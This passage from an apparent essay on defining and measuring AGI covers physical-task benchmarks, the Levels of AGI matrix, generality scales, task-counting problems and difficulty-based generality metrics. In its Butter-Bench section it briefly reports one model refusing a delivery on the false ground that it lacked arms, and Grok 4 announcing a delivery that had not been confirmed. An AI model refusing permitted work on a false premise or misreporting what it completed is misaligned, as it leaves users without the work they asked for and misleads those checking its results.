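Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDyna*, ran this comparison on a simulated robot with two arms. The tasks all involve things that move or change, such as dropping a ball into the red wagon of a passing toy train, switching off the heat before milk boils over, and catching whatever a mouse is about to knock off a shelf. Twelve people with a background in robotics did the tasks in two versions. In one, they steered the arms with a keyboard, using the same cameras as the AI systems. In the other, they acted on the objects directly with mouse clicks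 and arrow keys, without the arms. Three AI systems, trained on 3,500 demonstrations, attempted the same tasks using the arms.

| Tasks | People acting directly on objects | People steering the arms | Best AI system steering the arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks in the comparison | 77.1% | 50.2% | 14% |
| Timing an action to a repeating movement | 75% | 42% | 7% |
| Predicting where a moving object will go | 67% | 27% | 23% |

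Across all tasks, people lost about 27 percentage points by having to work through the arms and the keyboard. The best AI system was another 36 points behind them. So the body and its controls account for a substantial part, but less than half, of the difference between the AI and a person acting freely. Slow computing explains little of it, because pausing the simulation while the AI systems computed their next move changed their average success by at most 3 points.

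In the last two rows, people steering the arms did six times as well as the best AI system at timing an action to a repeating movement, but the AI nearly matched them at predicting where an object would go. Most of the shortfall in the prediction task came from the arms and the keyboard. An evaluator could not have told these cases apart from the AI's scores alone.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a real robot so simple that motor skill hardly mattered. The models controlled a wheeled platform without arms, using commands such as "drive", "rotate", "take a photo" and "go to this point on the map". The overall job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Three people who had seen neither the tasks nor the building used the same commands through a web page and averaged 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%. Each model had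 only five attempts at each task and these are models from 2025, so the exact scores matter less than how the models failed.

In one task, the person who wanted the butter had left their usual place, and the robot had to notice this and ask where they were. People succeeded every time and the models never did. In another, the robot had to wait until someone confirmed taking the butter, but Grok 4 announced the delivery and drove back to its charger six seconds later. A version of Gemini that Google had trained for robots averaged 27%, worse than the ordinary version. The models failed at noticing things, planning and dealing with people, which would count as cognitive abilities under any definition and have little to do with actuators or even motor control.

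Two of the other observations are relevant to Tan and Jaiswal's argument that even abstract planning has to take account of a particular body. One model tried to take the wheeled robot down a flight of stairs, and another declined to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions described the robot. The models avoided stairs once they were told that the robot had wheels. So a system can learn something about its body from a sentence, but Sharrock and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such constraint for a more complicated robot.

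Remote control can also make an AI look better than it is by handicapping the person it is compared with. The door-opening program of Xue and colleagues succeeded 83% of the time on a real humanoid robot. Operators using a virtual-reality headset and joysticks succeeded 80% of the time if they had more than three months of full-time experience, and 60% if they were beginners. The program was also faster than both groups. But almost any adult can open a door by hand, so beating remote operators doesn't show that the program opens doors better than people do.

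Training on a narrow task can also close the gap. In *Teleopit* (2026), operators used a humanoid robot to pick up a bottle and put it in a box, succeeding in 96 of 100 attempts. Two AI systems trained on those 96 successes then completed the task in 18 and 19 of 20 attempts, respectively. They did about as well as the operators, but success on one task in one setting provides very little evidence of breadth.

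An operator's success is also much more informative than an operator's failure. In *NestDex* (2026), people using one remote-control system never managed to move an object with tongs. With a different system that assisted them, they succeeded often enough to train an AI that then did the task by itself. The robot hand had been capable of the task all along, so an evaluator who blamed the hardware for the earlier failures would have excused the AI from a task it could learn.

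When a person succeeds and the AI fails with the same robot, the AI lacks something the person has, but what it lacks can differ between tests. In *Butter-Bench*, it was often attention to other people. On a real robot arm in *SAPS* (2026), an AI system closed a drawer in 25% of attempts and opened a cabinet in 5%, and occasional corrections from a person helped it recover. Those failures look more like weak motor control or trouble with objects in unexpected positions. People also have decades of practice with their own hands, so the failure shows that the AI lacks a skill, but not that it can't learn it. An evaluator using a definition based on learning, such as Shanahan's, would still have to measure how quickly the system improves.

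These comparisons undermine the actuator argument wherever a remote operator can do the chore. They don't prove the scope claim, since someone could accept that motor control is a software problem and still exclude it from general intelligence. But that person would need a reason other than the quality of the hardware.

These examples partly support the claim that physical tasks are good evidence of generality. Tan and Jaiswal think the real world is a convincing test because it is unpredictable, happens in real time and never repeats itself exactly. *Butter-Bench* exposed weaknesses that a written exam could easily miss. The bottle task is just as physical but reveals much less, because the systems had practised it. Unfamiliarity and variety seem to matter more than the use of a body in making a task good evidence. The physical world offers plenty of both, but an unfamiliar computer program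 or a difficult negotiation might too.

### From all human tasks to tasks at a computer

The early definitions covered more of the physical world than most recent ones do. Gubrud's 1997 definition referred to industrial and military operations, and Nilsson's 2005 definition referred to everything people are paid to do. Legg's wording restricted AGI to cognitive things, and the definitions by Hassabis, by Morris and colleagues, by Hendrycks's team, and by Burnell and colleagues kept that restriction.

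By 2026 some researchers were arguing that AGI had already arrived, based on evidence that included no physical tasks. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises the argument of Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who judge systems by increasingly demanding tiers. One tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They conclude that the leading language models meet both, but the same models would fall far short of Nilsson's definition.

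Definers may have dropped physical tasks because machines were bad at them, and there is some evidence for this. Morris and colleagues mention the slow progress of robots in the same paragraph as their principle. Elsewhere, they infer that OpenAI did not mean "economically valuable work" to include robotics, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence of what a definition from 2018 meant, since it shows only what the company later decided to work on. If the inference is right, the scope of the definition depended on the company's research.

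The dates fit this explanation poorly. Legg was thinking about machine intelligence in cognitive terms long before language models worked well. The narrowing was not steady either. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for judging AGI, including working as a competent cook in any kitchen. Hendrycks's team, which includes Marcus, also does not seem to have chosen tasks to make machines look good. It kept some that they were failing, such as storing new long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

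More likely, many researchers began with an interest in the mind, took the restriction to cognitive tasks for granted, and argued for it only briefly when they wrote it down. *A Definition of AGI* contains almost no argument for it beyond the sentence about actuators. Meanwhile, the tests became narrower than the definitions. In practice, leaving out the physical world has also excluded some of the thinking that people do there. For example, noticing that a colleague has left their desk takes no motor skill and should count as cognitive, but a test that consists of text, images, sound and a virtual mouse will rarely require it.

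### Reporting physical ability as a separate grade

People defining AGI can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by reporting physical ability separately. The third principle of Morris and colleagues treats physical ability as an addition to generality, not a condition of it, but their table has nowhere to record it. With separate reporting, a system that met the standard on 90 of 100 cognitive tasks and 5 of 100 physical ones would have two results, 90% and 5%. *A Definition of AGI* recommends publishing a system's whole profile along with its total, and evaluators could list a physical grade beside that profile.

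Such a grade means little unless the report also names the robot and gives a remote operator's results on the same tasks. In *RoboDyna*, for example, a score of 14% alone could reflect a weak program or clumsy robot arms, but comparing it with 50.2% for remote operators and 77.1% for people acting directly gives a fair idea of both. Using operator results also answers the objection about waiting for hardware, because evaluators can limit the test to tasks that someone has already done with that robot. But the task set would then grow whenever robots or remote controls improve, so evaluators would have to date their results.

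Goldfeder and colleagues could fairly reply that the cognitive grade alone would still determine who can use the term "AGI". Two grades do not settle what the term should mean, but they make it harder to use the term to obscure a lack of cognitive or physical ability. The cognitive grade is enough for a claim about reasoning or about work that people do at a computer. A claim that machines can replace human labour needs both grades to be high, because that labour includes the physical work of cooks, nurses and bricklayers.

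## Grading breadth separately from performance

After choosing a set of tasks, researchers still have to decide how many of them a system must do, and how well. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put nearly all the weight on the number of tasks, arguing that ChatGPT and its rivals were already AGI because they were general, whatever their flaws.

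### Breadth without reliability

Agüera y Arcas and the Stanford computer scientist Norvig count five kinds of breadth in language models. The models can discuss almost any topic that people have written about online, perform many kinds of task, handle images and sound as well as text, and converse in dozens of languages. They can also follow instructions for tasks that nobody trained them on, and most of the argument depends on this ability. For example, a user can define "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and ask for some. Earlier systems could do only the tasks their engineers had planned for, even when trained on several at once.

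The essay compares these models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but its users could program it for many kinds of calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. In their view, fixing every such flaw would mean building a superintelligence, which is a separate goal from general intelligence.

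In their reply, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis object that this lowers the standard for AGI. The models of the time could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, and Marcus and Davis doubted that any could competently cross-examine a hostile witness. They add that the World Wide Web also proved useful for far more than its original purpose, and nobody calls it an AGI.

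The comparison with the web is weak, because the web helps people do many things but does few of them itself. The point about reliability is much stronger, and it still holds even though later models have overcome many of those particular failures. A program that gave the same answer to every question could attempt any task, but nobody would call it broad. Likewise, ENIAC would not be famous if it had run every program but usually printed the wrong answer. A measure of breadth must therefore count only the tasks a system succeeds at, which requires a standard of success.

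People keep claiming that AGI has arrived as newer models come out. Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, lists serious claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other people still put AGI a decade or more away. AI abilities are very uneven, so Toner expects large gaps between the dates when AI meets different definitions of AGI. If AI had progressed evenly, as a child does from preschool to university, it would have met most of them at about the same time. Given this unevenness, a single yes or no on whether AGI has arrived leaves out much of what people want to know.

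### The Levels of AGI matrix

Morris and colleagues agree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality is crucial, but insist on measuring performance as well. Their *Levels of AGI* table has six rows for performance and two columns for generality.

| Performance level | Standard | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
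|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
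| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | Not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate and judged the language models in September 2023. The last column is therefore better evidence of how the scheme works than of what current systems can do.

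From level 2 upward, a system is compared with skilled adults, so its English prose is judged only against that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so their overall rating was Emerging. A chatbot that also played Go like AlphaGo would still be Emerging, because exceptional results on a few tasks can't raise the rating. Morris and colleagues want developers to publish the whole mixture of levels in each model's documentation, which would show the variation between tasks that the single rating hides.

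"Levels of AGI" deliberately leaves the generality column unfinished. It doesn't list the tasks, fix the share a system must pass, or decide whether some tasks are compulsory. It suggests that the share should be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since individual people are also inconsistent across tasks. But it also says that finding tasks people can typically do and the system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Read strictly, that requires success on every typical human task, while the rule itself requires only "most" tasks, which ordinarily means more than half. A developer and a sceptic could therefore both quote the paper accurately and disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

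Morris and colleagues call learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help prerequisites for generality, but they leave open whether a system must always pass tasks that test these abilities. They also want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This would make it harder to train a system for the test, but the share of tasks a system passes could then fall from one year to the next even if the system hasn't changed.

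### From two grades of breadth to six

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that the table gives generality only two values, when it comes in degrees. They argue that regulators need to know roughly how broad a system is, because a very specialised system may cause serious trouble in one industry, but a system that works in many industries can spread the same fault through all of them. They propose five levels of generality above zero and place four systems on the scale.

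| Level | What the system can do | Systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| G.0: Null value | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1: Single speciality | Master one specific task, such as one game, without being able to transfer that ability even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | Master a closely related set of tasks with a common structure and type of objective, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
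| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Operate successfully in different domains that need different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Operate successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5: Fully general AI system | Do the entire range of human cognitive tasks in all domains | None |

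This is a clear improvement at the narrow end. Morris and colleagues would class both AlphaGo and a self-driving car as "narrow", although driving takes a much more varied set of skills than Go.

Grading breadth separately helps less at the broad end of the scale, where people argue about AGI. G.4 runs from just over half of human cognitive domains to just short of all of them, so a system could nearly double its range without changing level. G.3 is also wide enough to include both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though Claude could operate a computer and coordinate longer jobs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that difference on their scales for autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings) and goal complexity.

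Newer models are hard to place for the same reason. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes the leading systems of early 2026 as superhuman at reading and recalling text, and expert at programming jobs that take several hours. It rates them worse than almost all people at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, coping with someone trying to cheat them, and learning from long experience. Whether that adds up to G.3 or G.4 depends on how many domains programming and project management each count for. Todd treats both breadth and performance as continuous and considers any cut-off for "general enough" ultimately arbitrary, although he thinks the human range is a natural place to put one.

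Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale also partly measures performance. "Master" and "operate successfully" are performance standards, but the scale doesn't define them with percentiles. If a system did every cognitive task slightly worse than most people, a lenient judge might rate it G.5 and a strict judge might not even rate it G.1.

Writers easily confuse grades of generality with grades of performance. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe both schemes as having five gradations of generality, but the five they list for Morris and colleagues, from Emerging to Superhuman, are levels of performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the same mistake in a footnote. The label "Level 3" is ambiguous unless the writer also names the scheme and, for the older scheme, the column.

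Shane Legg, who co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, has since used a scale that, unlike the paper's, distinguishes degrees of breadth above "general". According to The Decoder, he calls a system "minimal AGI" if it can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, and "full AGI" if it covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies.

### Two systems with the same performance grade

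A hypothetical test shows what a finer grade adds. It has 200 tasks, ten in each of 20 domains, and a system passes a task by reaching the 50th percentile of skilled adults, the Competent standard. System A passes every task in 12 domains and none in the other eight, for a total of 120 tasks, or 60%. System B passes every task in 19 domains and none in the last, for a total of 190 tasks, or 95%.

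If "most tasks" means more than half, both systems are Competent AGI in the two-column scheme. If it means at least 90%, only System B is Competent AGI, and System A is Emerging AGI as long as it does at least as well as an unskilled person on 180 tasks. The 90% threshold thus puts the systems at different performance levels, even though they meet the same standard on the tasks they pass and differ only in how many they pass. This happens because the scheme has only two columns and can't show that difference separately from performance.

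Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels also put both systems at G.4, because 12 domains and 19 domains are both a majority. The plain percentages, 60% and 95%, do separate them. If a project needs five different tasks picked at random from the list, System A can do all five about 8% of the time and System B about 77%. Real projects tend to draw on related tasks, so System A would complete more whole projects than this suggests, nearly all of them within its 12 domains. But the difference in breadth would still matter to someone choosing an assistant for unpredictable work.

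A percentage doesn't show which tasks a system fails. If System B's one failed domain is learning new skills, it lacks an ability that Morris and colleagues call essential to generality, and its 95% is misleading. If the failed domain is composing fugues, few users will notice. A graded scale therefore works best alongside a list of failures or a short list of compulsory tasks.

### The case against a separate grade

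Critics of a separate grade for breadth can argue that breadth isn't a property of a system, because it depends on what level of performance the examiner accepts as good enough and how the examiner divides the work into tasks.

In the matrix, too, a system's breadth depends on the pass mark. Morris and colleagues classed the language models of 2023 as general at the Emerging level but narrow at the Competent level, which the models reached for a subset of tasks such as short essays. Raising the pass mark can also reverse a ranking, as it did for the household assistant, which was the most general of the three systems at the 25th percentile but the least general at the median.

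A pass mark can also turn a small improvement into a large gain in breadth. If System A was at the 49th percentile on all 80 of the tasks it failed, a slight upgrade would take it from passing 60% of the tasks to passing 100%. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe a similar effect in arithmetic, which they credit to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. When a test has only five-digit problems and marks each answer right or wrong, models seem to acquire the skill suddenly as they get larger. When the test also includes shorter problems and gives credit for partly correct answers, the improvement is gradual.

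One response is to drop the pass mark and average the scores. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, start by defining generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This removes the threshold but combines breadth and performance in one number. A mediocre generalist that scores 60% on every task has the same average as a specialist that is perfect on 60% of tasks and scores zero on the rest. Dhar and colleagues recognise that the average is not enough and that it "changes arbitrarily with the sampling of tasks".

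The share of tasks passed has the same counting problem. The table below starts with System A's result and then splits some tasks more finely, without changing System A.

| How the list divides the work | Tasks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| One passed task, "translate a document", becomes ten tasks, one for each of ten languages, and the system passes all ten | 129 of 209 | 62% |
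| One failed task becomes ten failed tasks | 120 of 209 | 57% |
| Twenty passed tasks become ten tasks each, all passed | 300 of 380 | 79% |

Splitting one task in a long list makes little difference, and someone would have to split 20 to make System A look much broader. On a list of only ten tasks, splitting one passed task into ten would be enough, because it would raise the score from 6 out of 10 to 15 out of 19, which is also 79%. Splitting every task into ten equal parts would change nothing, so the harm comes from dividing some kinds of work more finely than others. Splitting can also reveal failures that a single pass would obscure, such as when a system translates eight of the ten languages well and two badly.

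Levels defined in words also depend on how an examiner counts tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's car G.2 because they treat driving as a bundle of tasks, but an examiner who counted it as one task could give the car G.1. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises the same problem for language models. Calling a model narrow because it "only does language" makes the idea of a single domain almost meaningless, but calling it general because it does many things within language erases the distinction between narrow and general.

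That paper's solution is to count how often people have to step in and adjust a system when its circumstances change. By this measure, a system that needs a hundred interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. The count is useful, but it is closer to a measure of independence than of breadth. A smoke alarm that runs for years without attention would score very well. Interventions are also as easy to split as tasks, since an engineer can make one large adjustment or ten small ones.

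*RAIL* (2026), a paper on classifying how ready AI technologies are for use, uses a single scale and grades each technology at the breadth its own description claims. In its account, the narrow version of a technology may be fully developed while the general version is still basic research, so a readiness level means little until the scope is fixed. For example, a speech recogniser tested only on airline bookings can get a high level if its makers claim only that use, but it gets the lower level that the evidence supports if they claim it understands everyone.

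This rule is hard to abuse, and it may be enough for judging a single product. But it records breadth in the description of a system's scope instead of in the grade. If System A and System B are each graded Competent within their own scope, a reader who wants to know which is more general has to compare the scopes without help from the grades.

### Limiting the effect of how tasks are counted

The simplest way to stop a developer from splitting tasks to suit a product is to use a list that somebody else drew up for another purpose. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares several such lists. Psychological theories of cognition offer about 10 to 20 broad abilities. The American occupational database O*NET has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO has about 14,000 skills. The short lists are easy to read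 but may hide important weaknesses, and a good result on a cognitive ability may not carry over to practical work. The long lists are closer to real jobs, but they are unwieldy and change as jobs change.

None of these lists is neutral. Majumdar argues that no standard distribution of tasks exists and that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of natural and cultural conditions. But with an outside list, the examiner can't choose the divisions after seeing the results. Examiners can also run the same system through two or three lists. If System B comes out broader on all of them, the result is unlikely to be due to how any one list divides the work.

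Another defence is to require success everywhere, so that passing many tests of one ability, such as memory, can't hide a weakness in another, such as social cognition. Burnell and colleagues move toward this by replacing the count of tasks with ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They describe three example profiles: below the human median on at least one faculty, above it on all ten, and at the 99th percentile on all ten.

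Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of their human sample, but that is true only of each faculty taken separately. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People's abilities tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher, but still well below half. Dividing the faculties more finely makes it harder to pass on all of them, whereas it can raise or lower the percentage passed. Nobody would pass if the rule applied to all 14,000 ESCO skills. The median Burnell and colleagues use also differs from the Competent level because it comes from a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, not from people skilled at each task.

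Legg's proposed test for AGI has two stages, according to The Decoder. A system first has to pass a suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people then spend months looking for a weak point, with full access to the system's details, and the system succeeds if they find none. Because one failure is enough, the test doesn't require counting tasks, and how they are divided hardly matters. The result depends instead on how many people search and how cleverly. The test is also pass/fail, so it can't show that a system with three weak points is broader than one with three hundred.

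Morris, Altman and colleagues propose a number for unevenness, the "jaggedness index". For each task, they work out how many standard deviations a model is above or below the human average, with a cap at three or so in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of those results:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

- N is the number of tasks.
- zᵢ is the model's capped result on task i, relative to people.
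- z̄ is the average of those results.

In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives J = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scores 2.29 and 0.47 above the human average on the same tests, which gives J = 0.91, so it is better on average and more even. Since the index uses distances from the human average, a slight improvement doesn't move a system from failure to success.

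But the index measures evenness, not breadth, so a system that was equally bad at every task would get a perfect score of zero. The index also depends on how the tasks are divided. Splitting the mathematics contest into ten contests with the same result would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's index from 1.50 to about 0.87, making it look more even than Gemini 3 Pro does on the original two tasks. Dhar and colleagues hope to avoid this by ordering tasks by difficulty, which makes the spread of a system's successes matter more than their number.

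Some comparisons of breadth hold however the tasks are counted. If System B passes every task that System A passes, and others besides, no way of splitting the tasks they were tested on can make System A broader at that pass mark. The order can reverse only if each system passes a task the other fails. Suppose System B fails only the negotiation domain, which System A passes. Splitting each of the ten negotiation tasks into ten would give System A 210 passes out of 290 and System B 190. An evaluator who publishes the full list of passes and failures lets readers check which case applies.

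## Calculating generality from results on easy and hard items

A list of passes and failures is more useful if it also gives the difficulty of each item. If a student solves hard equations but can't add 2 and 3, something is odd, but you can't tell from the total mark. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, built a measure of generality on this idea. They reason that no system with limited resources can do everything, so they call a system fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty.

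The opening example compares two systems on 24 test items, grouped into six tasks of four items each. Both systems get 15 items right. The first scores at least half marks on every task, while the second scores nothing on two of them, so the first looks more general. When the items are sorted by difficulty, however, the second looks more general, because it gets almost all the easier items right and fails the harder ones. The first misses items at every level of difficulty because it always fails in one of the four subject areas.

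### The curve, the area and the spread

An agent characteristic curve is a plot of a system's success rate against the difficulty of the items. The difficulties can come from the items themselves, such as the number of things to remember, or from how often other people or programs fail them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate four quantities from the curve:

- Capability, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, is the area under the curve, where ψ(h) is the success rate, from 0 to 1, on items of difficulty h.
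- The first moment, M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, is the same area with each success weighted by its difficulty.
- Spread, S = √(2M − Ψ²), is how far the curve departs from a single sharp drop.
- Generality, Γ = 1/S, is high when the spread is low.

If a system solves everything from difficulty 0 to 5 and nothing harder, its success curve is a perfect step. Its capability (Ψ) is 5, and the average difficulty of what it solves (M/Ψ) is half that, 2.5. The same ratio holds for any perfect step, so 2M equals Ψ² and the formula gives a spread of zero. Moving some of the system's successes from easy items to hard ones, without changing their total, raises M and therefore the spread.

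Three systems with the same capability show the range, on a test whose difficulties run from 0 to 10:

| System | Capability Ψ | First moment M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything below 5 and nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half the items at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Solves nothing below 5 and everything above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

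If the test has equally many items at each difficulty, all three systems get an ordinary mark of 50%.

If a system's curve only falls as difficulty rises, we can picture the system as having a limit that varies from item to item and solving each item that is easier than the limit. Capability is then the average limit, and spread is the limit's standard deviation. The first system's limit is always 5. The second behaves as if its limit were 0 half the time and 10 the other half, so its average and standard deviation are both 5. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this result for limits that follow a bell curve, and it also holds for other falling curves.

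A low spread helps users judge when to rely on a system. If a system has a spread of zero and solves one hard item, a user can rely on it for everything easier. People usually make that inference about each other, but Mitchell warned, in discussing exam scores, that it often fails for machines.

Spread is in the same units as difficulty, so a spread of 5 could be large on one test and small on another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore define a normalised generality that runs from −1 to +1. The three systems in the table should get +1, 0 and −1, in that order. The formula they print can't produce the positive values, however, because it requires the square root of a negative number for any system that does better than the constant 50% curve. There are two obvious repairs. One is to leave out the root, which gives

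γ = 1 − S² / (Ψ × (q − Ψ))

where q is the highest difficulty on the test. The other is to take the root without the minus sign and then restore the sign. Both give the right values for the three systems, but they differ in between. For a system that solves 75% of the items below 5 and 25% of those above, the first repair gives 0.50 and the second gives 0.71. The main text of the article doesn't specify which version lies behind its results. The averages it reports are therefore safer to compare with each other than to interpret one at a time, although the sign of each result is the same under both repairs.

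### What the experiments found

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and machines, mostly using data from earlier studies. In four of the tests, difficulty came from the items themselves:

| Test | Participants | Mean normalised generality | Correlation between generality and capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
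| Object recognition | People, macaques and six neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Memory for smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In the maze test, devised by the psychologist Alick Elithorn, people look for the route through a lattice that collects the most yellow dots. The correlation of 0.03 means that how far people got barely predicted how consistently they solved the easier mazes. About 13% had negative generality, meaning they tended to do better on hard mazes than on easy ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some of these people used a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle. But each person attempted only 23 mazes, so a few careless mistakes could also produce negative generality. Such noise also pushes correlations toward zero, so the true correlation may be stronger than 0.03.

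The letter series give clearer evidence that a system can have high capability without high generality, because the programs' methods are known. A typical problem is to continue a, c, e, g. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions had high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most people. They solved some hard series that fit their pattern and failed easy ones that didn't. MagicHaskeller, a tool that writes short programs to fit examples and has no special method for letters, was near the middle of the human range on both measures. Among people, the more capable also tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36.

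In the object test, each participant saw a distorted picture of an object, such as a zebra, for a tenth of a second, then chose between two clear pictures, such as a zebra and a dromedary. Capability and generality were almost perfectly correlated, and people scored highest on both. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have caused this. The pictures varied little in difficulty, so a group that did well had little room to be uneven. The results were also group averages, from 1,472 people but only five macaques, and averaging removes individual quirks. On the easiest pictures, where guessing would get 50% right, people and macaques always got more than 60%, while every network fell below 60% on some of them.

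The rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had met before, with up to 71 earlier smells to remember. Researchers usually score this task by counting correct answers in a row from the start, assuming that a rat's memory works well up to some number of smells and then fails. Instead, the rats' performance began to decline early but fell slowly, so their curves were nearly flat and showed no clear point at which memory failed.

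People aren't always the more general group. In a separate test based on simple learning environments, basic learning programs had about the same capability as people, and their successes were more concentrated on the easy items.

These tests also provide evidence on whether more capable systems tend to be less general. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who discovered the g factor, suggested that in people the factor is weaker in more able groups. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a clear negative correlation between capability and generality in only one of 13 analyses, which covered a set of programs for classifying flowers. This is evidence against a general trade-off, but not against Spearman's claim, which is about correlations between tests across a whole group.

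They also give a theoretical reason to expect systems with limited resources to become general. If all tasks are equally likely and equally rewarding, but hard ones use more energy or computing power, a system gets more successes from a fixed budget by covering the easy tasks first. An animal that can handle two easy situations will do better than one that can handle only a single hard one. Goldfeder and colleagues argue instead that limited resources favour specialists. The two arguments rest on different assumptions. Equal rewards are a reasonable simplification for an animal that meets many small problems, but they describe the labour market poorly, because AlphaFold's one hard task is worth more than thousands of easy ones.

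### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to measure the generality of language models instead of trying to measure their intelligence. They compare models' scores on ARC-AGI puzzles with their human preference rankings and their results on practical work such as coding. Models that score higher on the puzzles don't reliably rank higher with people or do better at practical work.

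They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should do many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent its ability, and that intelligence is a real property inside the system that explains its success. They keep only the first. This separation is sound because someone can value breadth without believing in an inner quantity called intelligence. But an evaluator still has to choose a task set, which Dhar and colleagues say should be diverse and representative.

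For the measurement itself they turn to agent characteristic curves, because two systems can have the same average although one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest. They describe a low spread as success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline, which matches the original measure. Their formula is different, though:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the items the system solves. The formula measures how widely the solved items are scattered around their own average, and it takes no account of whether they are at the easy end. Applying it to the three systems above, and to a fourth that solves everything on the test, gives very different results from the original:

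| System | Original spread | Spread by the formula of Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solves everything below 5 and nothing above | 0 | 3.23 |
| Solves half the items at every difficulty | 5 | 6.45 |
| Solves nothing below 5 and everything above | 7.07 | 3.23 |
| Solves everything up to 10 | 0 | 9.13 |

By this formula, the system that fails every easy item is exactly as general as the one that solves them all, and the system that never fails is the least general of the four. A system that solves only items below 1 would have a spread of 0.29 and rank as more general than all four. Dividing by the area under the curve, as in an ordinary variance, doesn't fix the problem. The first and third systems would still tie, at 1.44, and the flawless system would tie with the one that fails half of all items, at 2.89. Anyone applying the proposal by Dhar and colleagues would do better to use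 the original formula from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, whom they cite as the source of the relation between spread and generality.

They also offer a statistical argument for broad testing. If an evaluator averages a model's results on independent tasks, the error in the estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so 100 tasks give about a fifth of the error that four tasks give. This is a good reason to use many tasks, but it only concerns the average, and by their own reasoning the average is not enough.

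### Weak systems with perfect generality

Dhar and colleagues treat generality as the only thing an evaluation has to recover. But their argument against averages also applies to generality, because very different systems can have the same generality. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which introduced an earlier version of the measure, gives the example of one system that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and another that is perfect up to difficulty 2, both of which have infinite generality. A system that fails every item also has infinite generality under the 2021 formula, because its capability, first moment and spread are all zero.

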